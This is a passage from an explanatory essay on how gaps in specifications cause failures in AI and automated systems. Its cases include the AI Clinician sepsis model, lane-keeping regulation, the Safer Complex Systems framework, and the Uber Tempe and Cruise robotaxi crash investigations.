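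The explanation is convincing, but it means that a high score doesn't necessarily reflect good treatment. The extra vasopressors show that the program did not simply learn to withhold treatment, but the patients who dominated its score may still have been less ill than the rest.

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The average pressure for those four hours may look normal, so the doctor seems to have given a vasopressor to someone who didn't need it, and the program may learn to do the same. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is "quite coarse" and call it an initial compromise with the available data.

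The critics' most dramatic evidence is weaker. They rebuilt the program and presented a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended target for much of a 15-hour period while their version recommended no treatment. But their version used one-hour time steps and data from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues point out that one patient's case in a different model is little evidence about the original.

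A deeper problem affects every program that learns from such records. Doctors give the most vasopressors to the patients who look worst, which they judge partly by signs that nobody records. More of these patients die, so the drug can look more harmful than it is. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, notes that reinforcement learning on past records assumes that no such hidden factors exist, which is "rarely true". Komorowski and colleagues checked their model by simulating the doctors' own decisions, and it predicted a mortality of 22.47% against a real figure of 22.5%, but this did not test what would happen under different decisions.

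Parts of a learned policy may not reflect anyone's intention. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* tested a related algorithm on sepsis treatment and found that its policies could change significantly with the input variables, the time step, the reward and the random seed. The seed is an arbitrary number that starts the training, so doctors have no medical reason to prefer one seed over another, as they might with the reward.

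Komorowski and colleagues had described the program only as a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly to patients, and the 2018 score is best read with that in mind.

### Writing a rule into the reward

Some of the original team later worked with safety engineers to add part of the missing specification. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four kinds of hazardous decision. Two withhold treatment from a patient with very low blood pressure. Another gives the maximum dose of vasopressors when blood pressure is already high, and the last gives the maximum dose of fluids to a patient who already has too much fluid. The researchers subtracted 30 points from the reward for each such decision and retrained the program.

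| Who decides | Hazardous decisions in 984,269 recorded steps |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 |

The retrained program made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors, but the penalty removed only 1,150 of the original program's 20,079 hazardous recommendations, or less than 6%. This may be partly because of the penalty's size. Survival and death are 200 points apart, so a 30-point penalty is worth 15 percentage points of survival, and the program will still recommend an action classed as hazardous if it expects a larger benefit than that. Engineers could block such actions outright, but then they would have to trust their definition of a hazard, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors have no clear threshold for low blood pressure.

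When blood pressure was below 55, doctors gave little or no treatment in 53.7% of the recorded steps. Festor and colleagues found that these patients were often less ill in other respects, and suggest that doctors may have tolerated the low pressure deliberately rather than by mistake. If so, the new rule also misses part of the intention.

Festor and colleagues also report that making the program safer reduced its performance only slightly. They estimate scores of 99.5 for the original program, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. There is reason to doubt these numbers. The doctors scored 56.9 in the 2018 study, which used different data, and if the scale still ended at 100, a score of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died of sepsis.

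A doctor can reject bad advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care doctors treated simulated patients on a mock ward. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The researchers had written the advice and made the unsafe doses extreme, so doctors might catch fewer of a real program's subtler errors. The doctors looked at unsafe advice for longer, but they did not check the patient's chart or monitor more than usual.

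Researchers still disagree about how to put "treat the patient" into numbers. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its reward on an organ failure score throughout the illness, instead of survival at the end. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a study of doctors who receive AI advice, evaluates their decisions using experts' ratings of each combination of doses. Both are reasonable interpretations of the same intention, but a program that scores well on one measure could score badly on the other.

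The evidence still comes largely from past records. According to *ABC'S of AI*, a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients projected that a learned policy for starting vasopressin, a vasopressor, would reduce the odds of death by 19%. Hidden factors can also bias projections of this kind. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* discusses such limits more openly than most papers. It acknowledges that the memoryless assumption probably does not hold for sepsis, and presents its policy as a source of hypotheses, not a rule for treatment.

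### From images and words to movement

The pedestrian detector and the AI Clinician each learn one part of a larger job. In *end-to-end* driving, a single network learns to turn camera images into steering and braking, usually from recordings of human drivers. Rueß and Burton mention an experimental system of this kind from Nvidia. Engineers don't have to decide in advance which objects and categories the car needs, and the network can pick up habits that nobody thought to require, such as slowing down beside a playground, though it can pick up speeding just as easily. The recordings show what drivers did but not why, so a driver who waited behind a van because of a blind bend looks much like one who waited because he was on the phone.

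End-to-end learning can also remove an intermediate result that engineers could check. Rueß and Burton's condition on perception assumes that the controller receives a scene model, and an end-to-end network need not produce one. Engineers can still test whether the car stops for the pedestrian. When it doesn't, they may be unable to tell whether it failed to detect her or wrongly predicted that she would wait, and the two faults need different remedies.

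*Vision-language-action models* add broader knowledge. Developers take a network already trained on large amounts of text and pictures and train it to produce movements, so that people can instruct a robot or a car in ordinary words. The text contains much that engineers would otherwise have to spell out, very likely including the fact that a van with its rear doors open is making a delivery. These models are the most promising way to supply unstated intentions through learning, if learning can do so at all.

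Even so, a machine has to turn an instruction into motion, and much can be lost in that step. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act on the physical world, describes two problems. The *semantic-physical gap* arises because instructions leave out constraints of geometry, motion and contact. The *action-consequence gap* arises because the same command can have different results in different circumstances.

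Both appear when someone asks a robot to bring a cup. In an example with invented figures, the robot squeezes a 300-gram cup from two sides with a force *F* on each. The cup stays up if 2*μF* is at least its weight, 2.9 newtons, where *μ* measures the friction between cup and gripper. A dry cup with *μ* = 0.3 needs a force of 4.9 newtons, and a wet one with *μ* = 0.1 needs 14.7. If the cup buckles at 10 newtons, a squeeze of 6 holds the dry cup but drops the wet one. No sideways squeeze can hold the wet cup without buckling it, so the robot has to support it from below. "Bring me the cup" specifies none of these conditions. A model trained on text might well generate the answer, if asked, that wet cups are slippery, and still command a 6-newton squeeze on a wet cup.

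Broad knowledge can thus supply what most people would want, which is a real improvement on a list of rules. It is less likely to supply what a particular hospital wants if nobody wrote that down, and it does not guarantee that a robot will act on a correct general belief. Experiments are needed to find out how often robots fail to do so, but the usual measure, the task-completion rate, can fail to show this. The survey warns that this rate combines safe successes with those achieved by unsafe behaviour. Two robots that each deliver 90 cups out of 100 get the same score, even if one spills hot tea on a patient along the way. A fairer test would use instructions whose unstated part matters, such as a request for a cup that happens to be wet, and count only deliveries made in a way the requester would have been happy with.

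## How does a gap turn into a systemic failure?

A robot that grips every cup with 6 newtons will work until someone hands it a wet cup, which can slip. Similarly, most gaps in a specification cause harm only when a circumstance exposes them and every safeguard that should have caught the mistake then fails.

Safety engineers have a standard account of how small defects grow into accidents. McDermid and colleagues take it from the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie. A *fault* in a component puts the system into a wrong internal state, called an *error*, which may lead to a *failure* of the service that users rely on. For example, a cracked solder joint in a wheel sensor makes the brake controller compute the wrong speed and release the brakes. The failed brakes are then a fault in the car as a whole, where they can cause a further error and failure. To prevent this sequence, an engineer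 looks for the original fault, which in this example is the cracked joint.

Burton and McDermid define a systemic failure as a system-level failure that arises from interactions between the behaviours of the components, and from interactions with the environment or dependence on it. A broken part may contribute, but it would not fully explain the failure. McDermid and colleagues give two examples from aviation. If a badly made brake seizes and a tyre bursts on landing, the failure is not systemic. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, they see the unsafe behaviour as a product of the whole system, including the pilots. A rough test is whether a flawless part of the same design would have prevented the accident, and at Warsaw, new struts would not have.

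### From an omission to a collision

Burton and McDermid's definitions, combined with ISO's idea of a triggering condition, suggest a sequence from gap to harm. Suppose a company builds a system that drives on motorways at up to 110 km/h while the person in the driving seat reads.

1. *Complexity.* Motorways have breakdowns, roadworks, spilled loads and eccentric drivers, so the engineers cannot list everything that might appear in a lane.
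2. *A gap in the specification.* The law bans pedestrians from motorways. The engineers treat the ban as a fact about the road and require the car to respond only to vehicles, although they would all want it to brake for a person.
3. *Uncertainty.* Nobody in the company knows how often people walk on motorways, or what the software does when it meets one. Nobody has noticed that these are open questions.
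4. *A triggering condition.* One night, a driver gets out of a broken-down car and crosses the lanes on foot.
5. *Hazardous behaviour.* The software dismisses the person as clutter, and the car keeps its speed.
6. *Failed safeguards.* A separate emergency brake ignores anything that isn't shaped like a vehicle, so that it won't brake for shadows. The reader gets no warning because the car has detected no problem.
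7. *Harm.* The car hits the pedestrian.

Luck or a working safeguard can still stop the sequence after the third step. On most nights nobody walks on the motorway, and when somebody does, the software may happen to classify them correctly. The person who is reading may also look up. A long record without accidents is therefore weak evidence that the specification has no gap.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems. These systems may operate only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, but the regulation still requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses its path at up to 5 km/h. At higher car speeds, it requires only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". But 5 km/h is walking pace, and someone caught on a motorway would probably run. For cases outside the stated conditions,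 the regulation allows for the possibility that a car will not fully meet the general requirement to minimise risk.

### How the omission gets into the safety case

Burton and McDermid distinguish three kinds of uncertainty about such a system. *Specification uncertainty* is about whether the engineers have defined safe behaviour correctly and completely. In the example, the question is whether a car that responds only to vehicles is safe enough. *Technical uncertainty* is about how predictably the components perform. A detector may recognise a lorry in sunshine but miss it in spray, for instance. *Assurance uncertainty* is about whether the argument for the system's safety is complete and valid.

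Testing is good at reducing technical uncertainty. Suppose the engineers simulate 3,000 encounters with stationary vehicles and the car stops every time. If it missed one vehicle in 1,000, the chance of seeing no misses would be just under 5%, so they can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is lower than that. They write in the safety case that the car brakes for obstacles in its lane, and cite the 3,000 tests.

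The tests are sound, the statistics are right, and every requirement has a test. But the claim is about obstacles and the evidence is only about vehicles, and a reviewer who works from the same specification has little reason to notice the difference. Burton and McDermid point out that engineers also use their model of the operational design domain to judge whether their training and test data are complete. If that model has no pedestrians in it, the training data, the tests and the check on the tests will probably all omit them. Pedestrians would then be no safer if engineers ran 30,000 tests instead of 3,000, even though the safety case would look ten times stronger.

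Burton and McDermid call this extreme form of ignorance *ontological uncertainty*, in which a model lacks some relevant aspect of the world and nothing in the system or its assurance process indicates that anything is missing. They conclude that resolving it requires measures from outside the system. For the motorway car, police records of people struck on motorways would work, because police compile them independently of the car's specification.

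A correct safety case can also become wrong later. McDermid (2023), in *Identifying and Addressing Challenges for Safe and Secure Complex Systems*, gives the example of the expansion of British smart motorways, some of which use the former hard shoulder as a traffic lane. Trials had shown the design to be safe, but under different conditions. During the expansion, the authorities did not provide adequate refuges for broken-down cars or adequate equipment to detect stopped vehicles, and McDermid links these omissions to fatal accidents involving stopped traffic in live lanes.

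### What a shared assumption costs

A simple model shows how much depends on the safeguards. The rate of unprotected hazards, *r*, is

*r* = *λ* × *p* × *s*

where *λ* is how often the triggering condition occurs, *p* is the probability that it leads to hazardous behaviour, and *s* is the probability that all the safeguards then fail. Whether an unprotected hazard injures anyone still depends on luck.

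The following numbers are illustrative. A car meets a person on foot in its path once in 100,000 hours, and the software fails to brake for one such person in five. The emergency brake fails in 5% of cases, and the reader, once warned, responds too late in 20%. If the two safeguards fail independently, *s* is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. The result is 10⁻⁵ × 0.2 × 0.01, or 2 × 10⁻⁸, unprotected hazards an hour. Burton and McDermid mention a target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events an hour, which appears in EU rules on automated driving. The car's rate is a fifth of that target, so the car would seem to meet it.

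However, both safeguards rely on the assumption that anything worth stopping for looks like a vehicle. Let *q* be the share of the software's misses that happen because of this assumption. In those cases, the emergency brake ignores the person too, and the reader gets no warning. In the remaining cases, the safeguards fail independently as before, so

*s* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.01

If the assumption is behind half the misses, *s* rises from 0.01 to 0.505. The worst case is a car that never brakes for people because nobody required it to, and then *p* and *s* are both 1:

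| | Independent safeguards | Assumption behind half the misses | Car never brakes for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *λ*, per hour | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| *p* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| *s* | 0.01 | 0.505 | 1 |
| *r*, per hour | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Unprotected hazards a year among a million cars, each driven 300 hours | 6 | 303 | 3,000 |

The car would exceed the target if the shared assumption accounted for as little as about 4% of the misses. The engineers would not expect this, because they measured the 5% and 20% failure rates in tests with vehicles, where the assumption is true.

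A gap can also cause failures more consistently than an ordinary error, as the last column shows. A noisy detector misses only some people, so *p* may be small, but a car that lacks a requirement can do the wrong thing every time the condition occurs.

A full risk estimate adds up *r* over all triggering conditions. It leaves out conditions nobody has thought of, even if they add a lot to the real risk, so engineers who overlook more conditions get a lower estimate. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers are expected to argue that the remaining unknown conditions are acceptably unlikely to cause harm. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on setting the numbers. They also consider some unknown conditions inevitable in complex systems.

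At Warsaw, the spoilers and the thrust reversers relied on the same false assumption about landings. Both deployed only after the struts compressed, so the assumption made two of the aircraft's three means of slowing down unavailable.

### The Safer Complex Systems framework

The arithmetic shows what a shared assumption costs but not why nobody questioned it. To find that out, an investigator has to look beyond the car to the company that planned the tests and the authority that approved the result. McDermid and colleagues designed the Safer Complex Systems framework to bring these influences together. They developed it at the University of York for Engineering X, a collaboration founded by the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, and drew on accidents and incidents in aviation, transport, health care and supply networks. It has six elements:

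| Element | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of complexity | What makes the system hard to understand or govern | Several jurisdictions make rules for one system |
| Consequences of complexity | Problems that can lead to unsafe behaviour if nobody manages them | A semantic gap; standards that lag behind technology |
| Systemic failures | Failures of the whole system that affect safety | Inadequate regulation; a mismatch between the system's model and the world |
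| Exacerbating factors | What amplifies the problems or weakens the controls | No coordinating authority; events that people wrongly thought independent |
| Design-time controls | Measures taken before use | Independent assessment; diverse and redundant parts |
| Operation-time controls | Measures taken during use | Monitoring; rehearsals for emergencies |

In the framework, causes can lead to consequences and then to systemic failures. Controls are meant to interrupt this progression, and exacerbating factors make it more likely. McDermid and colleagues compare exacerbating factors to *common-cause failures*, in which a single cause disables several protections at once. The assumption about vehicle shapes would be one such cause.

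Each element has three layers. *Governance* covers laws, regulators and standards. *Management* covers the organisations that design, run and maintain the system. The *task and technical* layer covers the machine and the people who use it or are exposed to its risks. A problem in one layer can show up in another. In a German E. coli outbreak, infected beansprouts passed every required test and reached the food supply. McDermid and colleagues trace this to outdated standards and regulations.

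They also argue that people working in a single layer may be unable to prevent a failure that arises between layers. This is plausible for the motorway car. If different suppliers build the emergency brake and the driver warning, neither may know that both systems depend on the same assumption. A manager at the car company could find out by asking each supplier what its product ignores, and a regulator could require the company to ask.

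"Systemic failure" has a broader meaning in the framework than usual. It includes a regulator's decision to allow an unsafe system onto the road, which may happen years before anyone is hurt, or without anyone ever being hurt. Some events that would fall early in the seven-step sequence therefore count as failures.

### Lane keeping under a red X

In 2021, Burton and colleagues applied the framework to the planned introduction of automated lane-keeping systems in Britain. They trace the problem of the approved car that cannot obey a red X, the signal for a closed lane, to multiple jurisdictions, because one set of rules governs the motorway and another governs the car. Each set makes sense by itself, but the motorway's operator assumes that drivers can change lanes, while whoever approves the car assumes that its lane is open.

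Of the systemic failures, Burton and colleagues link the lack of a clear allocation of liability most directly to these separate rules. If the car hits a broken-down van beyond the sign, the manufacturer can say that it built an approved car, and the road operator can say that it closed the lane. They also point out that human drivers who see a car carry on under a red X may behave unpredictably, and that cars from different manufacturers may react differently.

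Before deployment, Burton and colleagues would extend the specification to cover smart motorway signs and make different manufacturers' cars consistent enough to operate safely together. During operation, they would let the road infrastructure direct the cars, for example to move them all the same way out of a closed lane or to part them for an ambulance. This would require more communication between cars and the road, and they warn that weak cyber-security could then create a common-mode failure, in which many cars fail together. Because the remedy for one gap would introduce a new shared weakness, they recommend repeating the analysis after such a change.

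The regulation has changed considerably since then. The original version, published in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), covered only passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, and did not let the car cross a lane marking even to evade a collision. An amended version took effect in January 2023:

| Version | Top speed | Ability to change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 60 km/h | Not required |
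| January 2023, systems up to 60 km/h | 60 km/h | Optional |
| January 2023, faster systems | 130 km/h | Required for a minimum-risk manoeuvre; otherwise optional |

The car performs a *minimum-risk manoeuvre* if it asks the driver to take over and gets no response, or if something serious breaks. The 2023 version also requires the car to obey the traffic rules of the country it is in and to respond to emergency vehicles. A car that can change lanes may do so when national rules require it, and a suitably equipped one may cross a lane marking to let an ambulance through.

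These changes narrow the gap but don't close it. Under the 2023 version, a manufacturer can still get approval for a low-speed system that cannot change lanes. When such a car meets a red X, it can only ask the driver to take over, and stop if he doesn't. The regulation allows the car to stop in its own lane, so it could stop in the closed lane. That is much safer than driving on, but it doesn't comply with the sign.

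A faster car must be able to change lanes when its driver is unresponsive, but this doesn't ensure that it can read an overhead sign. A requirement to read the sign would have to come from the general duty to obey traffic rules. The manufacturer's engineers have to translate that duty into a list of signs and responses for every country where they sell the car, and they can leave the red X off that list too. A further supplement, adopted in June 2025, allows ordinary lane changes only on roads where the car can detect how fast other traffic is approaching and handle it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

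Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the same UN forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules are built around a safety case and a safety management system. The proposal for a global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires simulated, track and road tests, and monitoring after deployment. This approach gives manufacturers more responsibility for finding omissions like the red X. If they derive all their tests from a list that lacks the sign, the safety case could be consistent but wrong, and monitoring would be the best chance of discovering the omission.

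### Which links has anyone demonstrated?

The link from a gap to hazardous behaviour is the best supported. In the Warsaw accident, it can be checked on paper, because the logic required the spoilers to stay down while the strut was uncompressed. Engineers can also test such a link by replaying an accident in a simulator, changing only the requirement, and seeing whether the collision still happens. The link from a shared assumption to the joint failure of safeguards is just as solid mathematically, but the arithmetic doesn't show how common such assumptions are.

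The evidence that complexity produces gaps is weaker. The simple logic at Warsaw also had a gap, so gaps can occur without complex software. To show that gaps become more common as complexity increases, researchers would need to measure complexity. Burton and McDermid propose *systematic task complexity*, the difficulty of modelling everything that matters to a function and its surroundings. They expect a speed-limit warning to have less of it than pedestrian recognition in a city, which is surely right. But they leave the criteria for assessing it to future research and expect only relative measures, so nobody can yet properly test whether gaps become more common with complexity.

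Even the order of the steps is uncertain. Burton and McDermid write in one passage that the semantic gap leads to uncertainty in the specification, and in another that uncertainties in the assurance process lead to semantic gaps. Both could be true. For example, engineers who don't know that people walk on motorways leave pedestrians out of the specification, and engineers who work from that specification never find out that people walk there. If both are true, the process is a loop, and describing it as a sequence of steps is a simplification.

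The links between layers are the most doubtful. Burton and colleagues say that the relationships are subtler than simple cause and effect, and that they drew the framework as a flow to make it easier to explain. McDermid and colleagues call the framework descriptive, and two years later McDermid still called it "largely descriptive" and said that there were few examples of its use, mostly after the event. The factors include competing objectives, competency gaps and rapid technological change. An investigator could find all of these in many organisations that have never had an accident, so finding them after an accident doesn't show that they caused it.

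Comparing systemic failures with near misses and successes would help explain how a gap turns into a systemic failure. McDermid gives one example, the failure of Britain's air traffic control system in December 2014. A hidden fault in old software reduced capacity, but controllers limited the traffic, staff followed rehearsed procedures, and experienced engineers had immediate access to the system. Controllers could still manage the traffic safely. The case supports the claim that operational controls can stop a gap from becoming a systemic failure, though McDermid chose it knowing the outcome.

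The lane-keeping analysis is better evidence because Burton and colleagues published it before the systems were in general use in Britain. They identified a real omission, but their paper can't be credited with the later amendments. *ALKS* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2020) records that Germany had proposed lane changes and a limit of 130 km/h by September 2020, before the original regulation took effect.

The red X example also fits poorly with the theory behind the framework. Burton and colleagues describe systemic failures as emergent, and therefore unpredictable from the parts, but anyone could find this problem by comparing the rules for the car with the rules for the road. It was an ordinary omission at the boundary between two organisations, and engineers can look for others like it in the same way. Human drivers' reactions to a car that ignores a red X would be closer to real emergence, but the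 paper includes no measurements of them.

Addressing an emergent effect can also become an ordinary requirement once people understand the effect. The 2023 regulation requires manufacturers to have strategies against *string instability*, its term for the growing slowdowns that cause stop-start traffic.

The framework would be fairly easy to test directly. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same design with several requirements removed, and let only one group use the framework's list of factors. If that group found more of the missing requirements, the framework would be worth using as a checklist, even if its arrows do not represent causes.

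## What do documented accidents show?

Until somebody runs such an experiment, accidents are the best place to look for gaps that caused harm. The records are unusually detailed for three companies' driverless cars in American cities. One of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, and Waymo's cars blocked traffic in the same city during a power cut in 2025.

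Anyone who knows how an accident ended can name the requirement that would have prevented it, but the engineers had to pick that requirement out of thousands without knowing which would matter. A fair judgement of their choices depends on what they could have known beforehand and what they would have given up by acting on it.

### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo testing Uber's experimental driving system hit a woman at 63 km/h and killed her. She was pushing her bicycle across the road, more than 100 metres from the nearest marked crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructs the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

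Uber's engineers wanted the car to avoid people on the road, but they specified this indirectly. The software classified each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and assigned most objects a goal, which it used to predict their paths. A vehicle's goal, for example, was generally to continue along its lane. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from marked crossings, and it treated "other" objects as stationary.

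The software also used an object's past positions to predict its path, but it discarded them whenever the object's class changed. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
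| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

A computer needs at least two positions to calculate an object's speed and direction. Each time the software changed the woman's class, it was left with only one. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software had a history again, but it combined that history with the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, although she was walking across the lanes.

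The missing goal for people away from crossings would not have caused the crash by itself. According to the NTSB, the software could still have predicted a pedestrian's path across the road from her measured speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one. The omission became dangerous because the software's label for her was also unstable and a rule discarded the evidence of her movement. An engineer who reviewed any one of these flaws separately might have found it tolerable.

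### A second without braking

The software did not place the woman in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation requiring deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator, an employee in the driver's seat, a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. After that second, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

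The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the woman when the one-second period began, travelling at about 70 km/h. To stop in time, it would have had to brake at about 8.4 m/s², which was over Uber's limit. Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached that level at once. Brakes take time to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under that limit, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach even 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact.

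Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Uber's records show that its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't attribute these collisions to needless braking, but they would have given an engineer good reason to worry about it.

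The mistake was to have no backup during that second. The Volvo had its own emergency brake, which could recognise pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake controller had no way to give one system's commands priority over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its own brake active. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the brake would have worked. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also tested a standard Volvo on a closed course, and the car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

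### The people who were supposed to catch it

With both automatic brakes out of action, braking in time depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had propped near the bottom of the centre console. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and it names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

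The NTSB also calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and blames Uber for doing too little about it. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It had given operators a tablet that made it easier to log unusual events, and it wanted to run more cars. The remaining operator had to do both jobs, with nobody beside her to notice the phone. Each car had a camera filming the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber also had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

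Arizona did not require a company that tested with a person in the car to apply for permission or explain how it would manage the risks. The federal government invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require them or evaluate the ones it received. The NTSB lists Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor, along with the woman's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine.

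The safeguards failed together partly because Uber had weakened each one in the belief that another would compensate. Uber let its software withhold braking because the operator was supposed to be watching. It switched off Volvo's automatic braking because its own system could brake, and it used only one operator because the tablet had made the work easier. Each reason sounds acceptable on its own but not in combination with the others, and no one at the company was responsible for reviewing them together.

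### Could Uber have known?

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He pointed out that more than 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections. But he wrote with hindsight and took his figures from an NTSB study published six months after the crash, so his statement is weak evidence of what Uber's engineers could have known.

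Part of Uber knew that pedestrians sometimes cross away from marked crossings. The company's training programme used motorised dummies on a closed track to prepare new operators for them, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians on test drives. Yet the software had no goal for these pedestrians. Uber also knew that some operators broke its phone policy. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 doing so and dismissed nine of them.

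However, the city had no record of a pedestrian injury on that stretch of road in ten years, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. These facts would have justified estimating a low risk at that spot, but hardly assuming that nobody would ever cross there. The median even had a brick path leading towards the road, and signs telling people not to cross.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and it removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, where unnecessary braking is less of a problem. The company returned to the road after nine months, and none of the changes seems to have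 needed a scientific breakthrough.

### Cruise: a rule for after the collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing ahead of them against a pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off and dragged her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

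Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, pieced together a timeline from Exponent's report and a second report by lawyers. In it, Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, lists these events after the car hit the woman:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
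|---|---|
| 0 | The software registers a side impact, although she has hit the front bumper |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car sets off to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | A wheel slips because of her legs, and the car begins to slow |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Everyone at Cruise would have wanted the car to avoid worsening a victim's injuries, but its specified behaviour depended on the type of collision. According to Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings, the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it had classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over makes sense after another car has scraped the door, because it clears the road and nobody is likely to be underneath. It is appropriate only if the classification is correct and nobody is under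 the car.

The triggering condition was a person so close to the front of the car that the car's body largely hid her from the lidar. The software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact. A map error made things worse because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane.

The usual safeguard, a remote human operator, came too late. The car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, too short a time for anyone to look at a video. A rule about wheel slip did help, though it had nothing to do with pedestrians. Without it, the car might have dragged the woman for up to 30 metres.

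Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and Koopman concludes that engineers have to look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects. The case fits ISO's definition closely, because the side-impact label was a shortcoming in performance and the rule that let the car move without checking for people was a shortcoming in the specification.

There was a similar omission before the crash. The robotaxi's software did not consider collisions between other road users, even though its predictions for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with one about two seconds before the Nissan hit her. Cruise writes that its car "unavoidably" struck her. Yet Koopman reports Exponent's finding that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It sent the braking command about half a second after she entered. No human could have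 reacted fast enough, so "unavoidably" would be fair for a human driver, but Exponent's finding contradicts it for the car.

Cruise paid for both reports, parts of Exponent's are redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show the company in the best possible light. That is a good reason to doubt any excuses in them, but much less so the admission that the car mislabelled the collision and dragged someone.

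### "An insane hypothetical"

Some Cruise staff dismissed the idea that the car should have tracked a pedestrian through such a crash, and one called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Their reaction is understandable, because few engineers would write a requirement for a case in which a hit-and-run driver throws a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi and its lidar then can't detect her.

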